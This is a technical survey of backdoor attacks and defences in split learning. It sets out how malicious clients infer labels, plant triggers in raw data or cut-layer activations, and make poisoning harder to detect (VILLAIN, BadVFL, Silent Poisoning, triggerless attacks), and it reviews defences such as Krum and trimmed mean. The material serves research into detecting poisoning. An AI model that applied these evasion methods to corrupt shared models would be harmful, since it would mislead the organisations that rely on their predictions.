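# Detecting backdoors planted by clients in split learning

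## How split learning works and what a poisoned client can do

Split learning trains one neural network on data that several parties hold and cannot pool. Each data holder, called a client, runs the first few layers on its own machine, and a server runs most of the others. The place where the network divides is called the cut layer. Raw data never leave the client. Instead, the client sends the server activations, which are the outputs of the client's last layer, and the server sends back gradients, which the client uses to adjust its weights and reduce the error.

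Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed the method for fields such as medicine and finance, where labelled data are scarce and privacy rules keep them apart. Later that year Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, described several configurations for hospitals, including small clinics that each have too few retinal images to train a good diagnostic model alone. The main advantage of split learning is that clients do little computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, each of 100 clients needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation, compared with 29.4 under federated learning, the better-known alternative in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server combines the results. Split learning did not always reduce network traffic. In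 a second comparison, each of 100 clients exchanged 6 GB under split learning and 3 GB under federated learning, and split learning used less only at 500 clients (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB).

A dishonest client can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, the client can train the shared network to classify pictures normally unless a small red rectangle appears in the corner, and then to label the picture "bird". The server never receives the training pictures, which protects the clients' privacy but leaves the server with little to check.

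### One training step, in three configurations

In vanilla split learning, the client holds the model's first layers, C, and the server holds the rest, S. One training step works as follows.

1. The client takes a batch of samples x and computes the activations z = C(x).
2. It sends z to the server, together with the correct labels y.
3. The server computes the prediction ŷ = S(z) and the loss L(ŷ, y), a single number that measures how far the predictions miss the labels.
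4. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates their weights, and sends the client the gradient at the cut, ∂L/∂z.
5. The client carries the calculation on through its own layers and updates their weights too.

Gupta and Raskar point out that split learning gives the same result as ordinary training. Applying C and then S is the same as applying the undivided network, and the chain rule lets the backward pass stop at the cut and resume on another machine without changing the gradients. The server has the activations and the labels, but not the raw samples or the client's weights.

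The term "vanilla" split learning covers two setups that differ considerably for an attacker. In Gupta and Raskar's algorithm, the client has the labels and sends them to the server, so a dishonest client can send false ones. Others use the term for a setup in which the server has the labels and the client has only the inputs. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks on split learning, Khan and Michalas (2025) use the second meaning and conclude that a backdoor is harder to plant in that setup because the client must first work out which samples belong to which class.

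Labels can be as sensitive as the data, for example when they record whether a patient has a disease. The U-shaped configuration keeps labels on the client by placing the network's last layers there as well as its first. The client holds the first layers (the head, H) and the last layers (the tail, T), the server holds the middle (the backbone, B), and the whole network computes T(B(H(x))). The client runs a batch through the head and sends the activations to the server, which runs them through the backbone and returns the output. The client feeds this output through the tail to get predictions and computes the loss using its private labels. It then sends the server the gradient of the loss with respect to the backbone's output. The server updates the backbone and returns the gradient with respect to the head's output.

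For each batch, the server receives activations from the head and gradients from the tail, but never the label, the prediction or the loss. This helps privacy, but it also gives a dishonest client a great deal of control. The client can relabel its samples or replace the loss function, and the server will update the backbone with whatever gradient arrives. For this reason, *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), a defence built for this configuration, treats it as the stronger threat model.

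The client has this control even when it holds very little of the network. Rieger and colleagues divided ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, into a head of 9,536 parameters, a backbone of 11,166,976 and a tail of 5,130. The tail is the final layer, which turns 512 features into ten class scores. The client holds the head and tail, which together make up 0.13% of the model's 11,181,642 parameters. This share depends on where the designer cuts the network. With VGG11, an older image network, the same researchers left 4,199,946 parameters in the tail, so the client held 31% of the model. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), a defence from an overlapping group, cut VGG11 nearer its output and left the client 7,050 parameters in total. The position of the cuts matters for detection because a server that can inspect only its own layers can check 99.9% of the model in the ResNet-18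 split but 69% in the first VGG11 split.

In vertical split learning, clients hold different features of the same samples, whereas in the two configurations above they usually hold different samples with the same kinds of features, such as the patients of different hospitals. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the vertical case in which one institution stores people's income and another holds their repayment records. Each client i runs its own bottom model Cᵢ on its part xᵢ of a sample and sends the server the result, eᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ), called an embedding. The server combines the embeddings, most often by joining them end to end, and passes the result through a top model. It holds the labels, so it computes the loss, updates the top model and returns to each client only the gradient for that client's embedding.

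A vertical client never receives a label, and it controls only some of each sample's features. In the default experiment of Dou and colleagues, four clients each hold part of the features, and one of them is malicious. But a client's bottom model also takes part in every prediction after training, so the attacker can supply the trigger itself whenever it wants the wrong answer. Dou and colleagues call this configuration "split learning", while much of the related work uses the term "vertical federated learning", so readers who compare results across papers need to check which configuration each one means.

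### Taking turns or training together

When there are several clients, Gupta and Raskar have them take turns training. Before a client starts, it asks the server which client trained last and loads that client's weights, either directly from that client or from an encrypted file on a server. Gupta and Raskar prove by induction that the result equals training on one machine with all the data, provided the samples arrive in the same order and the initial weights are the same. Rieger and colleagues and Sheybani and colleagues both use this sequential scheme, in which client i finishes training and passes its head and tail to client i + 1, while the server continues with the same backbone.

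In sequential training, each client starts from the model the previous client trained, so a backdoor can pass to later clients. Suppose that ten clients train in order and the third plants a backdoor. Clients four to ten then all start from a poisoned model. If the server examines the models only at the end of the round, it must discard seven honest contributions along with the bad one. Rieger and colleagues point out a second difficulty. Two clients with identical data would still end with different weights because they start from different weights, so the server cannot compare their updates for outliers, as defenders do in federated learning. A defence for this scheme has to act between one client and the next. It may also need checkpoint rollback, which discards a suspect client's training by returning to an earlier saved model.

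Honest successors sometimes help. Each one trains on clean data, and that training can overwrite a weak backdoor before anyone detects it.

In parallel training, all clients work on the same round. Vertical split learning usually runs this way because the server needs every client's features to make a prediction for a sample, although Dou and colleagues also tested rounds in which only some clients took part. The server receives a whole batch of activations at once and can compare samples with one another, which makes it possible to filter individual samples instead of judging whole models. Clients who hold different samples can also train in parallel. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) describe split federated learning, which adds federated learning's aggregation step to the client-side layers. They count serial training among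 split learning's practical weaknesses because it creates communication bottlenecks and slows convergence.

### What counts as a backdoor

Rieger and colleagues define the attacker's goal formally. Let F be the clean model, F′ the backdoored one, and t the label the attacker has chosen. Then

- F′(x) = t, if x carries the trigger;
- F′(x) = F(x), if it does not.

They also require that F(x) ≠ t for the triggered inputs, because a picture that the clean model would classify as a bird anyway is not evidence of a backdoor whose target is "bird".

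A trigger can be almost anything the network can recognise. Sheybani and colleagues used a red rectangle in a corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. On a table of forest observations, they used an elevation above 3,500 to make the model predict "aspen". Rieger and colleagues also tried a semantic trigger, one that occurs naturally in the scene. Their backdoor was meant to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. Such a trigger is harder to spot by eye because no one has to edit the picture.

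How a client plants the trigger depends on what it controls. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a defence for vertical split learning, distinguishes data-level attacks from representation-level attacks. In a data-level attack, the client poisons its local samples and lets its layers process them as usual. In a representation-level attack, it leaves the samples alone and alters the embeddings it sends. The attack is easier for a U-shaped client, which can put the trigger on its own samples and change their labels to t. A client without labels has to infer them before it plants the trigger, and attacks for both steps have been published since 2022.

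The second line of the definition separates a backdoor from poisoning that only lowers accuracy. An untargeted attacker flips labels at random, or sets them all to one class, and the model gets worse for everybody. Ordinary testing reveals this, and Rieger and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because they are simple to detect. Targeted poisoning without a trigger falls between the two, since the attacker teaches the model to confuse particular classes. Rieger and colleagues tried this by swapping the labels of two classes, for every pair in CIFAR-10. With no defence in place, the swap succeeded on average for only 22.7% of the affected samples. They attribute the low rate to the honest clients, who have many correctly labelled pictures of both classes and keep training the model on them. Hardly any honest clients have pictures of a car in front of stripes, so little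 in their data contradicts a backdoor of that kind.

An attacker also has reason to poison only part of a malicious client's data. In an undefended U-shaped system with two malicious clients out of ten, Rieger and colleagues varied the share of each malicious client's data that carried the semantic backdoor. At 50%, the backdoor worked on 88.7% of triggered pictures, and the model classified 67.9% of clean pictures correctly. At 100%, the backdoor worked on only 24.0%, and clean accuracy dropped to 51.0%. They tentatively suggest that a client who trains only on the target label skews the model in a way that the next honest clients easily undo.

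### How researchers measure success

Main accuracy (MA or ACC) is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy (BA), is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. A good defence keeps main accuracy near that of an attack-free run and reduces the attack success rate to that of an unattacked model.

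That level is usually above zero, as the models that Sheybani and colleagues trained with no attacker at all show.

| Dataset | Classes | Main accuracy, no attack | Attack success, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 74.63% | 3.71% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.29% | 0.23% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 86.65% | 1.19% |
| Forest Cover Type (tabular) | 5 | 99.79% | 0.00% |
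| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 57.11% | 0.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 66.36% | 0.09% |

Ordinary mistakes account for most of a clean model's apparent attack success. A clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of pictures, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.8% of pictures would be given the attacker's label by chance. With 100 or 200 classes, that share shrinks to a fraction of a percent. Errors are not spread evenly, though, and the trigger can add to them by covering part of the picture. Rieger and colleagues tested one clean model on pictures with a red rectangle, and it classified 946 of them as "bird", an apparent attack success of 10.5%. The same kind of trigger with the same target gave 3.71% in the table above, so the rate varies between clean models even on one dataset. A defended model with 5% attack success on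 CIFAR-10 may therefore be entirely clean, while the same rate on CIFAR-100 would need an explanation.

Sheybani and colleagues ran their defended system three times on MNIST. It discarded every poisoned model each time, yet attack success averaged 36.99% because a single run scored 100%. They then trained three clean models from different random starting points and put a white rectangle in the corner of every test digit. Each model gave the same answer for all the triggered digits, but that answer differed between models. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a black background, so the training images had almost nothing in the corners and the models responded to the rectangle arbitrarily. If that arbitrary answer matches the attacker's label, a clean model looks completely backdoored. The same test on CIFAR-10 showed no such effect. An average over a few MNIST runs can therefore mislead in either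 direction, so it helps to see the individual runs.

The false-positive rate is the share of honest contributions that a defence rejects. If eight of ten clients are honest and the defence rejects the work of one of those eight, the rate is 12.5%. Some defences reject a client's whole training turn and others reject single samples, so the unit varies. Sheybani and colleagues report two related figures. The poisoned removal rate is the share of steps with a poisoned model present at which the defence removed a poisoned model. The better benign rate is how often the defence passed over the newest honest model although it was available. The better benign rate is closer to a false-positive rate, and a high value means that training repeatedly returns to older models.

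Defences wrongly flag honest clients mostly when clients' data differ. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and the U-shaped studies simulate them by giving each client a main class. At an IID rate of 0.8, a client draws 80% of its samples from all classes and 20% from its main class only. These differences reduce accuracy even when the defence makes no mistakes. Sheybani and colleagues tested a hypothetical defence that always identifies the poisoned models, and its main accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.57% with fully mixed data to 36.24% at an IID rate of 0.4.

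Two further rates describe the strength of the attack. The malicious client rate is the share of clients the attacker controls. The poisoned data rate is the share of samples that are poisoned, but studies differ in which samples they count in the total. Sheybani and colleagues poison 75% of each malicious client's data, which with two such clients in ten is about 15% of all data if the clients hold equal amounts. Dou and colleagues poison 1% of all training embeddings. These figures are of little use for comparing the difficulty of the two tests until both are calculated on the same base.

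### The usual threat model

Most of this literature assumes an honest server and some dishonest clients, because a server's operator is identifiable and has a reputation to lose, whereas a client may be an anonymous phone. Honest here means that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with the attacker. The clients still do not trust it with their data, and in the U-shaped setting they do not want it to have the head and tail either, since a party with the complete model could mount stronger attacks on their privacy. Other defences help clients detect a malicious server that steers what their layers learn, including *SplitOut*, which uses an off-the-shelf outlier detector.

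The attacker fully controls its clients and can change their samples, labels, local layers and everything they send. Sheybani and colleagues assume that the malicious clients know one another and act together. The attacker does not control honest clients or have access to their data. It must preserve main accuracy to stay hidden, because the other parties could repeat the training if they noticed the attack.

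Papers differ in how many clients they assume the attacker can control. Rieger and colleagues allow at most N/2 − 1 of N clients, so four out of ten, because their defence looks for agreement among a majority. Dou and colleagues instead assume that most of the training data are clean. They also assume the attacker has a small set of labelled examples from which to infer the labels it lacks. Sheybani and colleagues claim to need no assumption about the proportion of malicious clients. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs its poison accordingly, is a harder and more informative test.

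### The discrete cosine transform

Several of the defences convert weights with the discrete cosine transform before comparing them. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and each coefficient gives the amount of one wave. For four numbers x₀ to x₃ in the usual scaling, the first coefficient is half their sum, and the coefficient for k = 1, 2 or 3 is (1/√2) · Σ xₙ cos(πk(2n + 1)/8), with n running from 0 to 3. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 5, −2.23, 0, −0.16. The 5 reflects the overall level, the −2.23 reflects the steady slope, and almost nothing remains for the faster waves. Reordering the list as 1, 4, 2, 3 gives 5, −0.77, −1, −1.85, so the level is the same but the fastest wave now accounts for the largest share of the variation. The transform loses no information, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 30 in both cases, as do the squares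 of the original numbers. The first two coefficients hold 99.9% of that total for the smooth list and 85% for the shuffled one. Keeping only the slow waves, or low frequencies, therefore compresses a smooth list very well but discards part of a jagged one.

To apply the transform to a network, defenders arrange the change in its weights over one client's training as a matrix and transform both the rows and the columns. Sheybani and colleagues then keep only the coefficients whose two frequency indices add up to less than half the side of the matrix. These low-frequency coefficients form a triangle in the upper left corner and make up roughly an eighth of the total. Unlike the Fourier transform, this transform outputs only real numbers, which is a practical advantage. The focus on low frequencies is based on earlier findings that they change most early in training, when a network is learning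 something new, and on the argument that a backdoor forces a network to learn something that contradicts what honest clients have taught it.

The order of the weights affects the coefficients, as in the shuffled example, but it need not affect what a network does. Gupta and Raskar note that a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! arrangements that compute the same function. Low frequencies in a weight matrix are therefore comparable only between models that share a layout. Clients in sequential split learning normally meet this condition because each one continues from weights that an earlier client trained.

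## 2022 to 2024: attacks that pass through the cut layer

In vertical split learning, a dishonest client can put a trigger on its part of a sample, but the server holds the label and trains the model towards it. Suppose the client wants triggered samples to be classified as "bird". If it marks a picture of a truck, the server still corrects the model towards "truck", and the network learns to ignore the mark. The network links the mark to "bird" only if the client puts it on pictures that the server already labels "bird", which is called a clean-label attack. The client therefore has to find out first which samples are birds, and that search can leave evidence.

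### Finding the target class without labels

Fu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) that a client can recover labels while following the protocol. The server's gradients train the client's bottom model to separate the classes, because that helps the top model predict. After training, the client adds a small classifier to its bottom model and tunes it on a few samples whose labels it knows. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, two participants each held half of every picture. With 40 labelled pictures, the attacker recovered 80.24% of the labels of the 50,000 training pictures, and with ten it recovered 65.54%. The same procedure with an untrained bottom model and ten labelled pictures gave 11.57%, little better than guessing, so most of the information came from the server's gradients.

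This passive attack leaves nothing at the cut for a server to find, since the client computes its activations honestly and infers the labels on its own machine. Fu and colleagues also tried an active version, in which the client enlarges its own training steps so that the top model relies on it more. The share of training labels recovered rose to 84.84%, while main-task accuracy fell slightly, from 82.80% to 81.39%. A server could in principle notice its top model giving one client's activations unusual weight, but a client with useful features would have the same effect.

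A third method works only when the server has no layers and just adds up the clients' outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for class i is pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class and pᵢ if it is not, where pᵢ is the predicted probability. Only the true class has a negative gradient, so the client can read off the label. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label on all six of their datasets this way. In split learning, the gradients pass through the top model before they reach the client, which hides their signs, but their size still carries some information about the label.

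*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the returned gradients to find samples of the target class, and the attacker needs only one sample known to belong to that class. The client sends the true activations for a sample of unknown class and records the size of the gradient that comes back, ‖g‖. The next time that sample comes up, the client sends the known sample's activations instead and records the new size, ‖ĝ‖. If the unknown sample also belongs to the target class, the server's loss stays low and ‖ĝ‖/‖g‖ is small; otherwise the loss jumps. On CIFAR-10, 96.08% of the samples the client selected this way belonged to the target class, compared with 68.12% and 76.35% for Fu and colleagues' passive and active methods.

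The extra precision requires behaviour that the server can see. Bai and colleagues expected a server to become suspicious if one client kept sending the same activations for different samples, so their attacker draws the substitutes at random from a group of samples it has already identified. Each substitute is an ordinary set of activations, but it will not fit the other clients' activations for the same sample. The server also computes the gradients itself, so it can see the loss jump on samples that it had been classifying well. The client tests 14 samples in each CIFAR-10 batch of 128, or about 11%, but later poisons only 1% of the dataset. A server that starts checking only when it expects poisoning would therefore miss the testing phase, when the client is more active.

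### Triggers in the activations

After the VILLAIN attacker identifies samples of its target class, such as birds, it adds a fixed pattern to their activations and leaves the raw data unchanged. The pattern alternates two positive values with two negative ones. The attacker adds it at the positions where activations vary most between samples, since changes are hardest to notice there, and scales it to that variation. During training, the attacker also randomly drops parts of the pattern and varies its strength so that the top model learns to respond to imperfect copies.

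Bai and colleagues poisoned 1% of each dataset in a system with two participants and no defence. The attack success rate was 98.68% on CIFAR-10, 100% on MNIST, 99.55% on CINIC-10, a larger collection of small pictures, and 92.79% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. Main accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.29% to 76.87%. When the attacker used a trigger that overwrote a few positions with fixed values instead of adding to them, success on CIFAR-10 was only 23.66%, even though the attacker had found the target samples equally well.

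The success rate also fell as the number of participants grew. On CIFAR-10 it was 98.57% with four participants, 65.59% with eight and 23.57% with sixteen. With more participants, each client holds a smaller part of the image, its activations make up less of the top model's input, and its label guesses are less accurate. Vertical systems usually link a few organisations, so the results with fewer participants are the more realistic ones.

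In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), by He and colleagues, the malicious client replaces all its activations for a handful of target-class samples with one constructed vector. It later sends the same vector for any sample it wants misclassified, whatever the other party sends. The attack's highest success rate across four datasets was 94%, with a negligible loss of accuracy on the main task. The later *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* presents an attack on networks that process linked records. This attack needs only four known target-class samples.

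When a vector replaces all of a sample's activations, the result no longer depends on the sample, so several samples in a batch may arrive with the same activations. He and colleagues report that their attack withstood various anomaly detection methods. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) question how practical these attacks are. They found that the vector remains highly anomalous even though the attacker keeps it within the largest values seen in clean activations. The largest value in thousands of samples is rare, so a vector near it stands out.

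### Triggers in the raw data

A client can plant a backdoor without editing its activations. In *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), published at a security conference in 2024, every number that crosses the cut is a true output of the client's bottom model. (An unrelated 2023 attack, from *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, has the same name.) The attacker uses a small labelled set to infer labels from its activations, then chooses a source class and a target class, say dogs and cats. It places a trigger of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels on copies of the dog pictures, in the part of the picture that most affects the classifier's loss. It then alters some of the cat pictures so that their activations fall close to those of the triggered dogs. The server trains on the altered pictures with their correct label, "cat", so it also learns to classify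 activations in that region as cats, including those of triggered dogs.

Naseri and colleagues measure the poisoned data rate as a share of the target class, while Bai and colleagues measure it as a share of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so dividing Naseri's rate by ten converts it to Bai's scale.

| Poisoned share of target class | Share of all CIFAR-10 training data | Attack success rate | Main accuracy (81% with no attack) |
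|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 93% | 70% |
| 10% | 1% | 85% | 77% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 72% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 81% |

With 1% of all data poisoned, BadVFL reached 85% attack success against 98.68% for VILLAIN, and it lowered main accuracy more. The networks and the choice of source classes differed, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with how BadVFL works. The attacker has to push two classes together, which makes the model confuse some clean pictures. When the attacker chose the two classes whose activations were already closest, dogs and cats, attack success rose to 89% and main accuracy fell another point, to 76%.

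A defender can also look for that confusion. Each sample's activations look normal on their own, since the bottom model produced them in the ordinary way, but some samples labeled as cats now have activations that lie among those of dogs. Only the server can check for this, since it alone holds the labels, and it would have to tell poisoned cats from cats that merely look like dogs.

The attacker behaves honestly while it gathers labels and starts poisoning only later. In 100-round runs on CIFAR-10, switching at round 60 gave the highest success rate, 85%. Switching at round 10 gave 35% because the label guesses were still poor, and switching at round 90 gave 37% because too little training remained. An audit of only the early rounds would therefore miss this attack, but a server that compared each client with its own past behavior might notice the change when the poisoning starts.

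Limiting the attacker's labelled examples did little to stop the attack. When the examples covered only 40% of the classes, overall label inference accuracy fell to 34%, but the attack still succeeded on 84% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. This is probably because the attacker needs good guesses only for its source and target classes. Keeping labels secret therefore makes the attack harder to start, but offers little protection once a client has a few labelled examples.

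### The client that owns the labels

The client needs none of this preparation in the U-shaped configuration, where it can relabel its own triggered pictures as birds. This is called a dirty-label attack, and it is stronger than a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned picture does show a bird and the network can classify it correctly without using the trigger. If a truck with a trigger is labeled "bird", only the trigger explains the label, so training pushes the network to learn it. The client can also start the attack with its first batch, without a probing phase that might expose it.

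Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the U-shaped exchange sends twice as much traffic across the cuts as vanilla split learning. The server can therefore inspect the tail's gradients as well as the head's activations. But the same client sends both, without the label the server would need to check one against the other.

The server cannot tell from one gradient whether a client lied about a label or the model made a mistake. Suppose the tail is a single layer with weights W, as in the ResNet-18 split of Rieger and colleagues, and the loss is cross-entropy. For a picture of class y, an honest client sends the gradient Wᵀ(p − e_y), where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y is a list with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. A client that has relabelled the picture as t sends Wᵀ(p − e_t), which has exactly the form of the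 gradient an honest client would send for a picture of class t that the model got wrong. Honest clients send many such gradients, especially early in training. A client that also changes its loss function or W has even more freedom to disguise its gradient.

In U-shaped split learning, the server cannot check one client's activations against another's, as it could in vertical split learning, because the clients hold data on different samples. The evidence the client controls least is the poison's effect on the server's own layers, the backbone, because the poison must change them for the backdoor to pass through. The client can hide part of the backdoor in the head and tail, which the server does not see, and pass both to the next client. Shabbir and colleagues add that split learning lacks robust ways to verify that a party trained correctly, and that colluding clients can exploit the way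 clients take turns.

The 88.7% success rate in the undefended U-shaped test described earlier showed that later training by honest clients gives only limited protection. Ordinary poisoning also works in vanilla split learning, where clients send labels to the server. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier client-side attack of this kind, in which the client adds triggered samples to its training data without reducing main-task accuracy. In this setting, though, the server receives the false labels and can compare them with the activations.

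### Why a malicious server found it harder

The server runs most of the network, so it might be more dangerous than the clients. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested this with honest clients and a malicious server that held the labels. The attacker had generous conditions, including a large 8 × 8 pixel trigger and its own dataset similar to the clients'.

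In the first method, the server secretly runs an extra client on poisoned data and mixes that client's loss with the honest client's before sending back gradients. The attack reached 100% success on MNIST, its best result, but had little success on most other combinations of dataset, network and cut layer, especially when the client held more layers. Most of the exceptions had a single client and a cut after the first layer. One network, StripNet, reached 78.6% on FMNIST, a set of clothing images, and 78.7% on CIFAR-10. In the second method, the server passes the client's activations through an additional network trained to turn clean activations into triggered ones. Success was close to zero in most tests of this method, while accuracy on the main task stayed high.

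Tajalli and colleagues explain the failure with the chain rule. For a client layer with weight w, input a′, weighted input z and activation a = σ(z), the gradient is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · σ′(z) · a′

The server controls only the first factor, and the other two depend on the client's data. An honest client's data never contain the trigger, so its layers are never trained to pass it on. A malicious client, however, feeds triggered inputs through its own layers, so the correct multiplication happens automatically.

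The suggested reason MNIST was an exception is that its pictures are so simple that a few client layers carry the trigger through to the server without having learned it, so the backdoor can be entirely in the server's part of the model. In a follow-up that supports this, handwritten letters from A to J behaved like the digits, while clothing pictures reduced to five classes still resisted the attack. Even on MNIST, a smaller trigger of 4 × 4 pixels had a success rate of 30% at best.

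In *Chronic Poisoning* (2024), by Yu, Zeng and colleagues, the server trains an imitation of the client's layers on a few triggered samples, then uses the gradients to push the real client's activations towards those of the imitation. The attack's success rate was 92.8% on MNIST with 500 of the server's own samples, 97.4% on a set of clothing pictures with 750, and 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 2,500. Clients could check for this attack because it alters the gradients they receive. In Pu and colleagues' attack on U-shaped split learning, the server behaves honestly throughout training and leaves the gradients unaltered. It records what the clients send and plants the backdoor in its own layers afterwards.

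A malicious server has to find a way to influence layers and data that it cannot reach. A malicious client already has the data and, in the U-shaped setting, the labels too. Tajalli and colleagues judged client-side attacks feasible, but noted that honest clients' turns can cancel an attack's effect and that any filtering on the server is also an obstacle.

### Attacks that leave less evidence

The attacks of 2022 to 2024 left fairly specific evidence. The attacker probed the server for labels, one client's activations differed from the other clients', or the poisoned samples lay in unusual places. Later attackers tried to remove these signs.

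*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that infers labels without the server's gradients. Each attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses samples and rebuilds them, on its own data. Using the few labels it knows, it also trains the network to place the compressed versions of samples with the same label close together. The attack has no probing phase, so a server that looks for swapped activations finds none. Adding noise to the server's gradients does not spoil the label guesses, because the attack doesn't use those gradients to make them.

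In Lee and colleagues' attack, several malicious clients share their parts of each sample over a private network, vote on which samples belong to the target class, and divide the trigger among themselves, either by cutting up one large trigger or by each planting a small one. This weakens any check of whether one client's activations fit the others', because some of the others are now deviating on the same samples. It also spreads the change over several clients, so each has less to hide. In tests on five image datasets, Lee and colleagues reported a success rate 30% higher than that of recent gradient-based attacks, at comparable main-task accuracy. Success rose further when the attackers had more links to one another.

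The attack still disturbs the gradients, however. Lee and colleagues prove that a backdoor keeps the server's model away from the point where training would otherwise converge, at a distance proportional to the disturbance. This lowers main accuracy, but the effect is an aggregate one, and a server without a clean model has no baseline for measuring it.

*Silent Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes the position of poisoned activations less unusual. The attacker steers its activations towards those of the target class and trains with a penalty on statistical differences from honest activations. This makes detectors based on distance or spread much less effective. The reported success rates are high, but the penalty that makes the attack harder to detect also limits its strength.

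*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vertical split learning that doesn't tamper with training. The attacker needs no backdoor because the server uses the client's activations for every prediction. The attacker follows the protocol during training, records its own activations and groups them by class using a few labelled samples. When the system is in use, it replaces a chosen sample's activations with false ones, made by amplifying and perturbing the centre of the target class's group. These strongly resemble activations from the target class, so the top model predicts that class.

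The attack leaves no evidence in training. No poisoned sample enters a batch, the gradients are honest, and the server's weights are those of a clean model. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help, because the earlier model is just as easy to fool. In systems with several clients, Liu and colleagues reported success rates 2 to 50 times those of three earlier attacks, and the attack still worked with 32 clients. The server can look for the attack only in the activations at prediction time. Liu and colleagues built a defence for that stage and found that it struggled on complex datasets.

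Strictly, the result may not be a backdoor. Under the definition that Rieger and colleagues use, an attacker turns a clean model F into a different model F′, and here the model never changes. The attack is closer to an adversarial example, an input crafted to make an unmodified model predict wrongly. The organisation that relies on the prediction suffers the same harm either way, but a defence that certifies clean training would not prevent the attack. The attack also has no real counterpart in the U-shaped setting, where a client's tail produces the prediction on that client's own machine, so the client would only be deceiving itself.

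The table lists the attacks with the places where a defender could look for them.

| Attack | Setting | What the attacker alters | Where the trace appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive label inference (Fu and colleagues) | Vertical | Nothing that crosses the cut | Nowhere at the cut |
| Active label inference (Fu and colleagues) | Vertical | The training steps of its bottom model | Server weights, which lean towards one client |
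| VILLAIN (Bai and colleagues) | Vertical | Activations, first by swapping them and then by adding a pattern | Activations; gradients while the client probes; server weights |
| Replacement vector (He and colleagues) | Vertical | All its activations for a few target-class samples | Activations, which repeat across samples; server weights |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | Vertical | Raw data of some target-class samples | Activations that sit oddly for their labels; server weights |
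| Data poisoning by a client | U-shaped | Samples and labels, and the loss if it chooses | Server weights; activations and gradients only weakly |
| Extra client or inserted network (Tajalli and colleagues) | Vanilla, malicious server | The loss, or activations after they arrive | Gradients that the clients receive |
| Chronic Poisoning (Yu and colleagues) | Vanilla, malicious server | Gradients | Gradients that the clients receive |
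| Dullahan (Pu and colleagues) | U-shaped, malicious server | Server weights after training | Server weights, which the clients cannot see |
| Cooperative attack (Lee and colleagues) | Vertical, several colluding clients | Raw data, with the trigger divided among clients | Activations of several clients at once; gradients |
| *Silent Poisoning* | Vertical | Activations, kept statistically close to honest ones | Activations, faintly |
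| Triggerless attack (Liu and colleagues) | Vertical | Activations at prediction time only | Activations at prediction time only |

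## Defences borrowed from federated learning and why they fell short

Researchers had built several poisoning defences for federated learning before anyone built one for split learning. In federated learning, the server averages the clients' models and returns the result, so all clients begin the next round from the same weights. This lets the server compare the clients' updates (the changes each one made to the weights) and look for outliers.

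### How each method treats a suspicious update

Krum trusts the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Suppose n clients send updates and at most f of them are malicious. The definition in *FAT* (2020), a study of adversarial training in federated learning, gives each update Vᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Vᵢ. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Here is an invented example with five clients, one of them malicious, and a model with only two weights. Each score adds up two squared distances, since 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

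| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| B | (5, 4) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| C | (4, 6) | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| D | (6, 5) | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| E (malicious) | (0, 9) | 25 and 41 | 66 |

Krum picks B. Plain averaging would have given (3.8, 5.6), some way from the honest clients' average of (4.75, 4.75). Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest ones. If it keeps three, it gets (5, 4.33).

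Trimmed mean treats each weight separately. The server sorts the values it received for that weight, drops the m largest and m smallest, and averages the rest. In the example, with m = 1, the server drops 0 and 6 for the first weight and 4 and 9 for the second, which gives (4.33, 5). The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, here (4, 5). *RobustFed* (2021) points out that Krum and trimmed mean both require the server to set an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance.

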